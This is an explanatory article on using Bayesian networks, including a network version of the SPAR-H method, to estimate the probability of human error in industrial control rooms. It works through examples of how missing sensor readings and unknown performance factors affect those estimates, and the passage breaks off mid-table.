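# Bayesian networks for estimating the risk of human error in control rooms in real time, and how they handle missing data

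## Human error in control rooms and what a Bayesian network computes

In a control room, a small crew runs a power station, refinery or chemical plant through screens, alarms and controls. The crew's chance of making a mistake rises when time is short or alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them, and falls again as the plant settles. Safety engineers have estimated the probability of such mistakes since the 1960s, mostly on paper and for whole classes of situations. Newer research tries to estimate it while the operator is at work, from whatever data the plant records. Much of this research uses Bayesian networks, which are probability models that can produce an estimate even when some inputs are missing.

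### What operators do, and what counts as an error

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) lists operators' tasks as monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and carrying out control actions. In a highly automated plant, operators can spend a long time monitoring without needing to act. Then something goes wrong. For example, the pressure in a storage tank drops below its limit and sets off an alarm. The operator acknowledges it, opens the screen for that part of the plant, works out which of several faults could have caused the drop, finds the procedure, switches a valve from automatic to manual and adjusts it until the pressure recovers. Other alarms may sound in the meantime, some from the same fault. An operator who has been out of the control loop also has to catch up with the state of the plant while doing this.

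In risk estimation, an error is a failure at a predefined task. In one of the simulator scenarios that Amazu and colleagues use, the main nitrogen supply fails and the operator has to switch to the backup. A run in which the operator never switches counts as an error, but this does not mean the operator was to blame. Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, notes that what looks like an obvious error in hindsight can have been a reasonable action given what the operator knew and believed at the time. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators cut off the emergency cooling water and the reactor core partly melted, but the signals on their control panel were unclear. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, go further and call the term "human error" itself biased, because it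 hides how the wider system failed. They also cite estimates that human failure causes 50 to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. Such figures are hard to interpret, because one investigator may attribute to operator error what another would attribute to a bad display.

The definition also has to cover both errors of omission, where an operator leaves out a required step, and errors of commission, where an operator does something wrong or unnecessary. Levine cites Korean operating records in which over 90% of the events caused by human error since 1991 were errors of commission. A model that counts only missed steps would leave out most of those events.

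The human error probability (HEP) is the chance that an operator or crew fails at a defined task in given conditions. An HEP of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred attempts. A performance shaping factor (PSF) is a condition that makes failure more or less likely (Levine and some others call it a "performance influencing factor"). Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2015), in *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification*, give as examples the quality of the procedures, the clarity of the indications, the time available and the number of simultaneous tasks. They add that analysts often just add up the effects of several PSFs, although one factor can amplify or offset another.

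### Why conventional analysis gives no running estimate

Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies possible human errors and estimates their probabilities. It developed in the nuclear industry as part of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a plant is to suffer each kind of accident. An HRA analyst typically breaks a task into steps, judges the state of each performance shaping factor (PSF), and then looks up or calculates a human error probability (HEP). One older method lists an estimate for each type of task, while another, SPAR-H, multiplies a standard value by a number for each PSF.

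This suits a design review or a licensing decision, which requires an estimate of how often crews in general would fail in a certain kind of accident. It is of little use to a shift supervisor who wants to know whether a particular operator, facing the current alarms, is about to miss something. Amazu and colleagues object that analysts make the calculation before or after the event, in many steps, using expert assessment and no objective data on the particular situation. An expert's rating of the operator's stress therefore comes too late to help during the alarm. The ratings also depend on who makes them. Levine reports that two large comparison studies, one American and one international, traced differences in results to both the methods and the analysts' expertise and thoroughness.

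Some newer methods let the PSFs change over time. Xiao and colleagues describe one that combines SPAR-H with a simulation of how the factors evolve in a nuclear control room. This is a step towards a running estimate, but the method simulates how stress rises during a typical accident rather than measuring it in the room.

### The network and its arithmetic

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has a node for each variable and arrows between nodes, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has a single list of probabilities.

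Groth (2014), in *Bayesian Networks*, a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses a network with three nodes. Time (good or bad) and Training (applicable to the task or not) both point to Error. Time is good with probability 0.9 and training is applicable with probability 0.8. The rest follows by multiplication:

| Time | Training | Probability of this combination | Probability of error, given the combination | Product |
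|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Applicable | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.072 |
| Good | Not applicable | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Bad | Applicable | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Bad | Not applicable | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The products add up to 0.151, which is the probability of error before anyone has observed anything. (The slides print the first two products as 0.72 and 0.45, a slip of the decimal point; their total is right.)

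The general rule behind the table is the factorisation

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

The probability of any one combination of values for all the variables is the product of one entry from each table. For Groth's network, P(Time, Training, Error) = P(Time) × P(Training) × P(Error | Time, Training). This rule assumes that once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph except its own descendants. The assumption makes the model much smaller. Twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million possible combinations of values, but if no variable has more than three parents, the tables need at most 20 × 8 = 160 rows.

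The values that someone actually observes and enters in the network are the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence e:

P(H | e) = P(e | H) × P(H) / P(e).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators fail at a certain alarm task 10% of the time, and that a high alarm rate in the first minute precedes 70% of the failures and 30% of the successes. If the alarm rate is high in the first minute of a new event, what is the probability that the operators will fail?

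- Failure together with a high rate: 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07
- Success together with a high rate: 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27
- Probability of failure, given the high rate: 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 0.21

The reading doubles the risk, but success is still far more likely than failure. With a normal alarm rate, the same calculation gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 0.05. The starting value matters as much as the reading. If operators fail at the task only 1% of the time, the same high alarm rate raises the probability of failure to 0.023.

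The arrow in this network runs from the outcome to the alarm rate, although a flood of alarms is more plausibly a cause of failure than an effect of it. Bayes' rule works in either direction, as long as the probability tables match the arrows. HRA researchers usually draw the arrows from cause to effect because experts can more easily estimate how time pressure affects the chance of an error than how likely time pressure is given that an error occurred.

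### What a live estimator has to do

A system that estimates the risk of human error while an operator works must handle incomplete inputs, combine expert judgement with scarce data, answer within seconds, give a probability and show the reasons for it. Bayesian networks do all of this fairly well, though they have drawbacks.

Amazu and colleagues argue for using networks in control rooms in large part because networks can work with partial inputs. A logistic regression, the standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, needs a value for every input, so somebody has to fill each gap before it can run. A network instead averages over the possible values of an unobserved factor, weighting each by its probability. In Groth's example, when time is bad and the training is unknown, the probability of error is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34. This treats the gap itself as uninformative, which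 is not always true. For example, an eye tracker may lose the operator's gaze for the same reason that an error is likely.

Expert judgement and data can go into the same network because each table can be filled in separately. Levine filled the tables of three networks from nuclear simulator training records, expert knowledge and the psychological literature. But the tables grow quickly as factors are added. In a toy model from Podofillini and colleagues, the human error probability depends on the quality of the interface (four states) and the complexity of the task (three states), so experts have to supply twelve probability distributions. A third factor with three states raises this to 36, and eight factors with three states each would require 6,561, which is too many to ask experts for.

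Asking experts for only a few of the distributions and interpolating the rest saves a lot of work. In the toy model, the experts describe the four extreme combinations. On a scale from 1 (very low HEP) to 5 (very high), a simple task gets 1.2 with a very good interface and 4.8 with a very bad one, so the two interfaces in between get 2.4 and 3.6. Podofillini and colleagues acknowledge that the number of extreme combinations also grows exponentially (eight factors have 256) and that, when it comes to checking the interpolated values, "anything goes within the anchors".

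Most of these networks also use tables with a finite number of rows, so their builders have to divide continuous quantities into classes. If "high alarm rate" begins at ten alarms in ten minutes, the network treats eleven and sixty alarms as the same evidence, but nine and ten as different. The output can lose detail in the same way. The toy model has five HEP classes, each covering about a factor of ten, and its "moderate" class runs from 0.0032 to 0.032. An operator whose risk rises from 0.004 to 0.03 stays in that class, although a supervisor would probably want to know about the increase.

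Speed is rarely a problem for a small network. The computer only multiplies and adds table entries, which takes well under a second for a few dozen sparsely connected nodes. Speed can be a problem for larger and denser graphs. *Data-driven human error accident risk control*, a March 2026 review by Li, Zhou and colleagues, describes a "complexity ceiling" in which the computing and modelling effort grows exponentially as researchers add the changing and non-linear aspects of human behaviour, and many of them fall back on oversimplified linear assumptions.

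Because the output is a probability, plant staff can set an alert threshold for it or use it in the rest of their risk assessment, which they could not do with a workload score of seven out of ten. But the output is reliable only if the starting probability suits the plant, as the 1% example shows.

A Bayesian network can also work backwards from an error to its probable causes, so a supervisor can inspect the reasons behind an estimate and see which factor the evidence points to. If an error has occurred in Groth's network, calculating from the tables above raises the probability that time was bad from 0.10 to about 0.23, and the probability that the training did not apply from 0.20 to about 0.36. Li and colleagues prefer this built-in transparency to tools that explain an opaque model after the fact, because they think such tools pick up associations and miss the mechanism.

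These results depend on the graph, which in most cases somebody assumed. Suppose the invented alarm task has a second reading, that the operator is slow to acknowledge alarms, which occurs in 66% of failures and 34% of successes. If both readings depend on the outcome and are otherwise independent, together they raise the probability of failure to 0.33. But the same 66% and 34% would also arise if operators were slow in 90% of events with a high alarm rate and in 10% of the others, whatever the outcome. In that case, slowness adds no information about the outcome once the alarm rate is known, and the correct probability is still 0.21. An analyst who used the first graph in the second case would count the same evidence twice, and the output would not show the error.

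### How the method spread in HRA, and where it stands

The standard account of the early work is a review by Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2015), in *Bayesian belief networks for human reliability analysis* ("belief network" is another name for the same thing). They explain the appeal of the method by the state of the field. HRA has few data and relies heavily on judgement, so analysts like a model that they can draw as a picture, fill from different kinds of sources and use to express their uncertainty. The review covers 26 studies from 2006 to 2013, mostly from the nuclear, oil and gas, and aviation industries, and sorts the applications into five groups:

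- the influence of management and organisation
- the relationships among PSFs
- extensions of existing HRA methods
- the dependence of one error on another
- operators' awareness of the situation

None of the groups is defined by real-time use. In this period, Bayesian networks mainly gave analysts a better tool for offline work.

The gaps that Mkrtchyan and colleagues found mostly concern how researchers obtain the probabilities. Researchers typically used data for some probability tables and judgement for others, with no systematic way to combine the two in one table. They often asked experts for probabilities one at a time, which makes the result hard to trace. Levine, summarising the same review, adds that the studies also relied on experts for the graphs, with little record of how the interviews were conducted, and that analysts defined the states of their variables in very different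 ways. A year before the review, Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2014), in *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses*, had already complained that researchers paid more attention to what networks could model than to how the probabilities were set.

In the same 2014 paper, Podofillini and colleagues tried to remedy this by building a network for errors of commission with an algorithm that fills whole tables from a few weights. They ran the network on real plant events. Earlier expert assessments of those events fell within its 90% range, but its estimates were off at both ends of the scale. This was not a hard test, because the same collection of events had informed the network and the benchmark was itself expert judgement. *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang,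 2016) compared five such methods of filling tables from partial judgement.

Ten years after the review, the method is common, but researchers still make the same complaint. Xiao and colleagues find that many recent attempts to bring artificial intelligence into HRA use Bayesian networks, with examples from shipping and offshore drilling. They still list the shortage of good real-time data on human performance and the reliance on subjective judgement among the field's main problems. Li and colleagues, who reviewed 95 articles, report that the use of Bayesian networks and causal graphs has surged since 2020, but that the field lacks real-time monitoring and ways to update the models as conditions change. Better software will not fully solve these problems, because strict safety rules keep accidents rare and the safest plants therefore provide the fewest failures for estimating probability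 tables.

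## An error probability when some factors are unknown: the SPAR-H network

Most methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) need a rating for every performance shaping factor (PSF), but analysts often have no good basis for one. Plant records may show how much time a crew had, but no instrument measures how stressed the crew was or how misleading they found a display. Groth and Swiler (2012), in *Use of a SPAR-H Bayesian Network for predicting Human Error Probabilities*, object that SPAR-H, the multiplier method mentioned earlier, makes analysts rate every PSF even when they lack the information, which adds guesswork to the human error probability (HEP).

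Groth and Swiler's solution was to rebuild SPAR-H as a Bayesian network. The full account is in *Use of Limited Data to Construct Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2013), a Sandia National Laboratories report with the accepted manuscript of their journal article in its appendix. They chose SPAR-H because over 70 American nuclear plants and the regulator already used it. Researchers had proposed several HRA methods based on Bayesian networks by then, but no American commercial plant used one.

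### The SPAR-H rule

SPAR-H starts from a nominal HEP, which is 0.001 for an action (such as opening a valve) and 0.01 for a diagnosis (such as working out which fault caused an alarm). The analyst chooses a level for each of eight PSFs and multiplies:

HEP = nominal HEP × S₁ × S₂ × … × S₈

Here Sᵢ is the multiplier for the chosen level of factor i. The multiplier is 1 for a nominal level, 10 for barely adequate time and 2 for high stress. An action with barely adequate time and high stress, and all other factors nominal, therefore has an HEP of 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02. If the time is inadequate or the operator is unfit for duty, SPAR-H sets the HEP to 1 regardless of the other factors.

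With several bad factors the product can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a second formula for cases where three or more factors have multipliers above 1. If S is the product of all eight multipliers,

HEP = (nominal HEP × S) / (nominal HEP × (S − 1) + 1).

Suppose the procedures for that action are also incomplete, which has a multiplier of 20. Then S = 400, and the HEP is 0.29 instead of 0.40.

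The rule for when to apply this correction misses some cases that need it. *The Employment of Empirical Data and Bayesian Methods in Human Reliability Analysis* (2007), a collection of workshop papers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), points out that two factors are enough to push the first formula's result above 1. Unavailable procedures and a misleading display, with multipliers of 50 each, give an HEP of 2.5. Groth and Swiler reduce such results to 1.

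Neither publication mentions it, but the two formulas imply that an additional bad factor can lower the HEP. Incomplete procedures (20) and a misleading display (50) give an HEP of 1 for an action. If the operator is also under high stress, there are three bad factors, so the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.67. An analyst who rates one situation at a time may never notice this, but on a live display the estimated risk would drop when the operator became more stressed.

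### Building the network

The network has nine nodes, one for each of the eight PSFs and one for Error. An arrow runs from each PSF to Error, and no arrows connect the PSFs to each other. The conditional probability table for Error needs a row for every combination of PSF levels, or 19,440 rows, which the SPAR-H formulas fill automatically.

The network also needs a prior for each PSF, which the formulas do not provide. A prior is the probability that a variable has a given value before anyone enters evidence about it. The original method does not need priors because the analyst always picks a level. If nothing is known about a factor, the analyst picks "insufficient information", which has a multiplier of 1. In effect, SPAR-H treats a display that nobody has assessed the same as one assessed as normal. Groth and Swiler removed the "insufficient information" level and used the prior when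 a factor is unknown.

### Known, unknown and partly known factors

When the analyst knows all eight levels, the network gives the same HEP as SPAR-H. The HEP is 0.001 for an action with every factor nominal. It is 0.01 if the ergonomics (the quality of the displays and controls) are poor and the other factors are nominal.

Now suppose that the analyst knows the other seven factors are nominal but has no information about the ergonomics. The network averages over the possible levels, as Groth's small network did for unknown training (the technical name is summing out, or marginalisation):

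| Ergonomics | Prior | HEP at this level | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.159 | 0.0005 | 0.00008 |
| Nominal | 0.683 | 0.001 | 0.00068 |
| Poor | 0.136 | 0.01 | 0.00136 |
| Missing or misleading | 0.023 | 0.05 | 0.00115 |

The total is 0.0033, which matches the figure Groth and Swiler report and is more than three times the SPAR-H answer. It is an average across the ergonomics levels, and no single level has that HEP. There is an 84% chance that the ergonomics are nominal or good, in which case the HEP is 0.001 or less. The two bad levels have a combined probability of only 16% but contribute 77% of the total. The estimate therefore depends most on the probabilities of rare conditions, which experts find hardest to judge. If a misleading display were twice as likely as the prior assumes, and the nominal level less likely by the same amount, the average HEP would rise to 0.0044.

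The network can also use partial knowledge. If the analyst can rule out "good" and "missing or misleading", the network sets those two probabilities to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. Nominal becomes 0.683 / (0.683 + 0.136) = 0.834 and poor becomes 0.166, which gives an HEP of 0.0025. If the analyst instead states that nominal and poor are equally likely, the HEP is 0.0055. People easily confuse these two inputs. Ruling out the other levels keeps the prior odds of five to one in favour of nominal, whereas stating that the two are equally likely replaces those odds with a much more pessimistic judgement.

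The same arithmetic works for experience and training, where the multipliers are 0.5 for high, 1 for nominal and 3 for low, and the priors are one third each. With the other seven factors nominal, unknown training gives an HEP of 0.0015. If the analyst knows only that training is not high, nominal and low each have a probability of one half, and the HEP is 0.0020. Both results are recalculated from the manuscript's multipliers and priors. Groth and Swiler's 2012 project poster, *Using limited data to construct Bayesian Networks for Human Reliability Analysis*, gives 0.08 and 0.11 for the two cases. Those figures cannot be right, because even low training only triples the nominal HEP, to 0.003. The poster used a different prior for training, and its figures are probably a hundred times too large.

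### Which gaps matter most

Some unknown factors affect the HEP far more than others. The last column of this table gives the HEP for an action when one factor is unknown and the other seven are nominal. The ergonomics figure is also in the manuscript, and the others are new calculations from the published multipliers and priors.

| Factor | Levels: multiplier (prior) | HEP if only this factor is unknown |
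|---|---|---|
| Available time | Expansive: 0.01 (0.023); extra: 0.1 (0.136); nominal: 1 (0.683); barely adequate: 10 (0.159) | 0.0023 |
| Stress | Nominal: 1 (0.841); high: 2 (0.136); extreme: 5 (0.023) | 0.0012 |
| Complexity | Nominal: 1 (0.500); moderate: 2 (0.341); high: 5 (0.159) | 0.0020 |
| Experience and training | High: 0.5 (0.333); nominal: 1 (0.333); low: 3 (0.333) | 0.0015 |
| Procedures | Nominal: 1 (0.450); poor: 5 (0.300); incomplete: 20 (0.200); not available: 50 (0.050) | 0.0085 |
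| Ergonomics | Good: 0.5 (0.159); nominal: 1 (0.683); poor: 10 (0.136); missing or misleading: 50 (0.023) | 0.0033 |
| Fitness for duty | Nominal: 1 (0.841); degraded: 5 (0.159) | 0.0016 |
| Work processes (such as safety culture and communication) | Good: 0.5 (0.159); nominal: 1 (0.819); poor: 5 (0.023) | 0.0010 |

(The table omits inadequate time and unfit operators. Their source gave them no probability, and Groth and Swiler assigned one in a million to each.)

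Procedures are the most useful unknown factor to investigate. Looking into work processes would hardly change the estimate on average, although it could still reveal a multiplier of 5. Stress, which researchers working on live monitoring often try to measure, ranks second to last. This ranking depends on the SPAR-H multipliers, so a method that gave stress more weight would order the factors differently.

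When all eight factors are unknown, the network's HEP for an action is 0.078, or about one failure in thirteen attempts. This is 78 times the nominal value, and Groth and Swiler consider the difference important enough to need further study. They suggest that the experts' priors may be too pessimistic, or that SPAR-H's nominal value of 0.001 was already meant to cover ordinary variation in the factors. In the second case, averaging over the priors counts that variation twice. The correction formula also has a large effect. Multiplying 0.001 by the average multiplier of each factor, with no correction or upper limit, would give 0.38.

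The priors also affect inferences from an error back to its causes. If an error has occurred and nothing else is known, the probability of barely adequate time rises from 0.16 to 0.45, and that of incomplete procedures from 0.20 to 0.42. An investigator could use these probabilities to decide what to check first. But procedures would be a leading suspect after almost any error, because the priors make bad procedures common and the multipliers raise the probability of error when procedures are bad.

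### Where the priors came from

Groth and Swiler took the priors from the NRC collection, where Sankaran Mahadevan calls them "assumed" in a paper. Mahadevan combined expert judgement with limited knowledge of how the factors vary to get numbers for a worked example.

The priors appear to be rough estimates. The four for ergonomics (0.159, 0.683, 0.136 and 0.023) are the areas under a normal, or bell-shaped, curve cut at one standard deviation below the mean and at one and two above it. The priors for time, stress, complexity, fitness and work processes also match areas under this curve. Training has equal thirds, and procedures have round numbers. Apparently, whoever set the priors assumed a bell shape for six of the eight factors and did not count how often American control rooms have misleading displays.

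Mahadevan's example also uses 80 incident reports from nuclear plants, 52 of which involve a human error. Ergonomics are rated in 68 of the reports and are poor in 60 of those, whereas the prior probability of poor ergonomics is 14%. Frequencies from these reports could not simply replace the priors, because plants write no incident report when everything works. Mahadevan warns that the sample is probably biased towards failures and that using it to update HEPs would introduce error.

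Better sources exist for some factors. Utilities know how long their operators have held a licence and when they last trained for a given accident, though they rarely publish this information. To show the effect of real data, Groth and Swiler used the ages of workers in the American electric power industry as a stand-in for experience. They counted workers aged 45 and over as highly experienced and those under 25 as inexperienced, which gave priors of 0.55 for high, 0.40 for nominal and 0.05 for low. With all factors unknown, changing this one prior out of eight lowered the HEP by more than a quarter, from 0.078 to 0.057. (The poster gives 0.0567 for the same case, probably because its training prior was similar.) Groth and Swiler admit that age is a crude measure of experience, since an older worker may be new to the job.

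Simulators are another source. *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, by Groth, Smith and Swiler, uses simulator records to update the HEPs that existing methods assign.

### Why the known factors do not help with the missing one

Summing out is more useful when the available readings reveal something about the missing one. In general, the weight on each possible value m of a missing factor should be its probability given everything observed:

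P(error | evidence) = Σ P(m | evidence) × P(error | m, evidence), summed over all values of m.

In the SPAR-H network, no arrows connect the PSFs, so they are independent of each other until somebody enters evidence about the error itself. A system that estimates risk before an error happens has no such evidence, so P(m | evidence) is just the prior, P(m). Even if an analyst reported that time is short, the procedures are incomplete and the operator is exhausted, the probability of high or extreme stress would stay at 16%, the same as with no evidence.

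In practice, performance shaping factors (PSFs) tend to occur together. In Mahadevan's incident reports, the multipliers for procedures and ergonomics have a correlation of 0.68, so plants with bad procedures often had bad displays too. The SPAR-H manual acknowledges such links. In a doctoral dissertation, Groth had already complained that few HRA methods account for them, and had built a network of interactions among PSFs from nuclear plant data.

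Groth and Swiler show how to add one such link, an arrow from available time to stress, but give no numbers for it. The following invented probabilities show what the arrow does. They keep each stress level about as common overall as in the original priors:

| | Nominal stress | High stress | Extreme stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is barely adequate | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Any other level of time | 0.925 | 0.067 | 0.008 |

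Suppose an operator has barely enough time for an action, the stress reading is missing, and the other six factors are nominal. Without the arrow, the average stress multiplier is 1.23 and the HEP is 0.001 × 10 × 1.23 = 0.012. With the arrow, the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.9, and the HEP is 0.019.

Information also flows against the direction of the arrow. If the operator's stress is high and the available time is unknown, Bayes' rule raises the probability that time is barely adequate from 0.16 to 0.58. The HEP is then 0.012, compared with 0.005 without the arrow. A network with realistic links can therefore use the other readings to partly make up for a lost one, as long as the loss is not a sign of trouble.

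With the arrow, somebody has to estimate a table of probabilities for stress instead of a single list. The arrow could also lead to double counting, because the developers of SPAR-H already considered the links between factors when they set the multipliers. Groth and Swiler expect that adding arrows while keeping the old multipliers would overstate the risk.

Even a well-estimated arrow affects only the probability of high stress. The multiplier still assumes that high stress doubles the HEP in every situation. Another paper in the NRC collection tested a similar assumption by comparing ratings of the PSFs with the time crews in plant simulators took to bring an accident under control. The same factor slowed crews down in some scenarios and sped them up in others, and its importance varied from plant to plant. The paper therefore argues against fixed multipliers. It had too few crews for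 the number of factors it analysed, as it acknowledges, and it measured time instead of errors, so its results cast doubt on fixed multipliers but do not refute them.

### What a live version would need

The SPAR-H network is an offline tool. An analyst enters ratings for a predefined task, and the network returns one HEP. The NRC's step-by-step guidance on SPAR-H is also for risk analysts who assess events and plant conditions. In a control room, the main problem would be the ratings the network needs as input.

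A plant computer records alarm rates and mouse clicks, neither of which is a PSF level. Groth and Swiler show how to model a factor in more detail by adding four nodes that describe an operator's training and point to the training factor, without changing the rest of the network. This suits training, which is on file and does not change during a shift. Stress would instead need a node for each measurement, with an arrow from stress to the measurement and a table of how often the measurement is wrong.

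That table affects how much a sensor reading changes the estimate. Suppose a sensor signals raised stress in 80% of cases where stress is high or extreme and in 20% of cases where it is nominal. With the SPAR-H prior, a signal raises the probability of high or extreme stress from 0.16 to only 0.43. If the other factors are nominal, the HEP for an action becomes 0.0016. Entering "high stress" as a fact would give 0.0020, but that ignores how often the sensor is wrong.

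The priors would also have to suit the situation in which the system is used. They describe nuclear plant operations in general, but a live system matters most in the few minutes after something breaks, when the probability of having barely adequate time is surely higher than 16%. The system would also have to recognise what the operator is doing. When an operator stops diagnosing a fault and starts adjusting a valve, the nominal HEP falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so a system that missed the change would use a value ten times too high.

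Finally, the SPAR-H network doesn't use earlier readings. If the stress reading was high for ten minutes and the sensor then fails, the network goes back to the prior, under which the operator is probably calm. A real-time version would need an arrow from stress a minute ago to stress now, which would make it a dynamic Bayesian network.

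## When a missing reading can be ignored and when it cannot

When the ergonomics rating was missing, the SPAR-H network averaged over its possible levels. This is correct only if the reason a reading is missing is unrelated to the risk of error. That may be true for a display that nobody has had time to inspect, but it is doubtful for an eye tracker that loses the operator's gaze during an emergency.

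### Gaps in live readings and gaps in past records

Data can be missing while the model is running, as when a sensor fails, or from the records used to build its probability tables. A model can have either problem without the other. For example, *Multivariable Prediction Model for Suspected Ocular Myasthenia Gravis* fitted a Bayesian network for a disease of the eye muscles to patients with complete test results, then applied it to older patient records in which some examinations were missing.

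A Bayesian network can always return a probability when data are missing, but whether that probability is right depends on why they are missing. General claims about these networks tend to blur the distinction between missing readings that can be ignored and those that cannot. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) makes the usual argument, which holds for the calculation, that a network "readily handles situations where some data entries are missing" because it encodes the dependencies among all the variables.

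### Three kinds of missingness

The statistician Donald Rubin sorted the reasons into three kinds in 1976:

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a gap is the same whatever is happening. An example is a network fault that drops one message in fifty, regardless of the state of the plant or the operator.
- **Missing at random:** the chance of a gap depends only on things that were recorded. Suppose a plant logs mouse movements only on its newer consoles, and always records which console the operator used. The console then fully explains the gaps.
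- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a gap depends on something unrecorded, possibly the missing value itself. An eye tracker that loses the gaze of stressed operators is an example if nobody measures their stress.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because such gaps can be entirely systematic. Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, describes two medical tests, the second of which doctors perform only if the first is positive. The second result is still missing at random, because the first result is recorded and fully determines whether the second is missing.

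In Jaeger's notation, X stands for all the variables, including those nobody observed, and M for the pattern of gaps. Rubin's condition is that P(M = m | X = x) has the same value for every x that agrees with the recorded data. If the alarm rate is high and the attention reading is missing, the condition holds only if the tracker was equally likely to stop working whether the operator's attention was low or normal, and whether the operator was about to fail or succeed.

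### What a lost attention reading does to the estimate

The invented alarm task from earlier can show how much this matters. Operators fail at it 10% of the time, and a high alarm rate precedes 70% of failures and 30% of successes. Now add an eye tracker that reports low attention in 60% of failures and 20% of successes, and assume that the two readings are independent once the outcome is fixed. All the figures in this example are invented. If the alarm rate is high and attention is low:

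- Failure with both readings: 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.042
- Success with both readings: 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.054
- Probability of failure: 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.054) ≈ 0.44

If the attention reading is missing and the network sums it out, only the alarm rate counts, and the probability is 0.21, as before.

Suppose, however, that the tracker drops out in 50% of failures and 10% of successes, perhaps because operators in trouble lean forward or turn to a colleague. The dropout is then evidence like any other:

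- Failure with a high alarm rate and a dropout: 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.035
- Success with a high alarm rate and a dropout: 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.027
- Probability of failure: 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.027) ≈ 0.56

A missing reading is a stronger sign of failure than a reading of low attention, because dropouts are five times as common in failures as in successes, while low attention is only three times as common. A display that ignored the dropout would show the supervisor a risk of 0.21.

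Informative missingness also changes the meaning of the readings that do arrive, since a working tracker is mildly reassuring:

| Attention reading, after a high alarm rate | Risk if the network ignores dropout | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Normal | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.56 |

A routine check might miss the problem because, over all events with a high alarm rate, the estimates that ignore dropout average 0.20, close to the true failure rate of 0.21. The large error occurs only in the 18% of these events in which the tracker drops out.

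Ignoring the gap is valid if dropout depends only on the alarm rate, for example because a flood of alarms overloads the data link. At a given alarm rate, a dropout is then equally likely for failures and successes, so its probability cancels and the answer stays at 0.21. This works only if the alarm rate is recorded. Suppose the alarm log is down and the link drops the attention reading in 40% of events with a high alarm rate and 5% of the others. A dropout then makes a high alarm rate more likely, and the probability of failure is 0.17 instead of 0.10.

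Jaeger restates a proof that ordinary updating is correct for every possible observation if and only if the missing-at-random condition holds, in a form that also covers partly observed values. The proof depends on the difference between a fact being true and somebody observing it. Jaeger illustrates this with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door A of three, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door B to show a goat. Updating only on the fact that the prize is not behind B gives A and C equal chances. But the host was certain to open B if the prize was behind C, and only half as likely to do so if it was behind A, so the probability that the prize is behind C is two thirds.

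A missing report can also be evidence that nothing is wrong. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (Peot and Shachter, 2013) argues that diagnostic systems should not treat an unmentioned symptom as merely unobserved, because people tend to mention what is wrong with them. The paper adds a "report node" to each symptom, with a table of how often people mention the symptom when it is present and when it is absent. In its example, patients mention a rash in 95% of cases when they have one and comment on its absence in 19% of cases when they do not. If operators reported display faults in a shift log at the same rates, and 10% of displays had a fault, a blank entry would lower the probability of a fault to 0.7%.

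Peot and Shachter tried this on a network for nerve disorders of the hand. After they entered three symptoms of one disorder, report nodes cut the probabilities of the competing disorders by more than a factor of ten. This was one illustrative case, so it shows that the effect can be large but not that the diagnoses became more accurate.

### Why the same dropout can be harmless in training

A hypothetical record of the invented task contains 10,000 past events, all with known outcomes. The tracker dropped out in half of the 1,000 failures, leaving 500 readings, of which 300 (60%) show low attention. It dropped out in a tenth of the 9,000 successes, leaving 8,100 readings, of which 1,620 (20%) show low attention. Dropout removed a larger share of readings from failures than from successes, but both percentages match the task's true values because dropout removed low and normal readings at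 the same rate within each group.

The attention table is therefore sound. In the training records, the dropout depends only on the outcome, which is recorded, so the readings are missing at random and the gaps can be ignored. In live use, the outcome is not yet known, so the same tracker fault produces gaps that depend on something unrecorded, and ignoring them gives 0.21 instead of 0.56. Jaeger notes that learning and live inference need conditions of the same mathematical form, but the condition can fail in the control room even when it holds for the training records.

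Discarding the incomplete events would make the estimates worse. Only 8,600 events would remain, 500 of them failures, so the base rate would appear to be 5.8%. A network with that prior would estimate a risk of 0.13 after a high alarm rate and a dropout.

The training tables are biased if dropout depends on attention. Suppose the tracker loses the reading in 60% of low-attention events and 10% of normal-attention events, whatever the outcome. The remaining records then show low attention in 40% of failures and 10% of successes, instead of the true 60% and 20%. With these tables, the estimated risk for a high alarm rate and low attention is 0.51 instead of 0.44.

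A simple remedy covers both cases. *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) recommends that if a gap bears directly on the quantity of interest, "missing" should become one of the variable's possible values. For the original dropout rates, the attention table would be:

| Outcome | Low attention | Normal attention | No reading |
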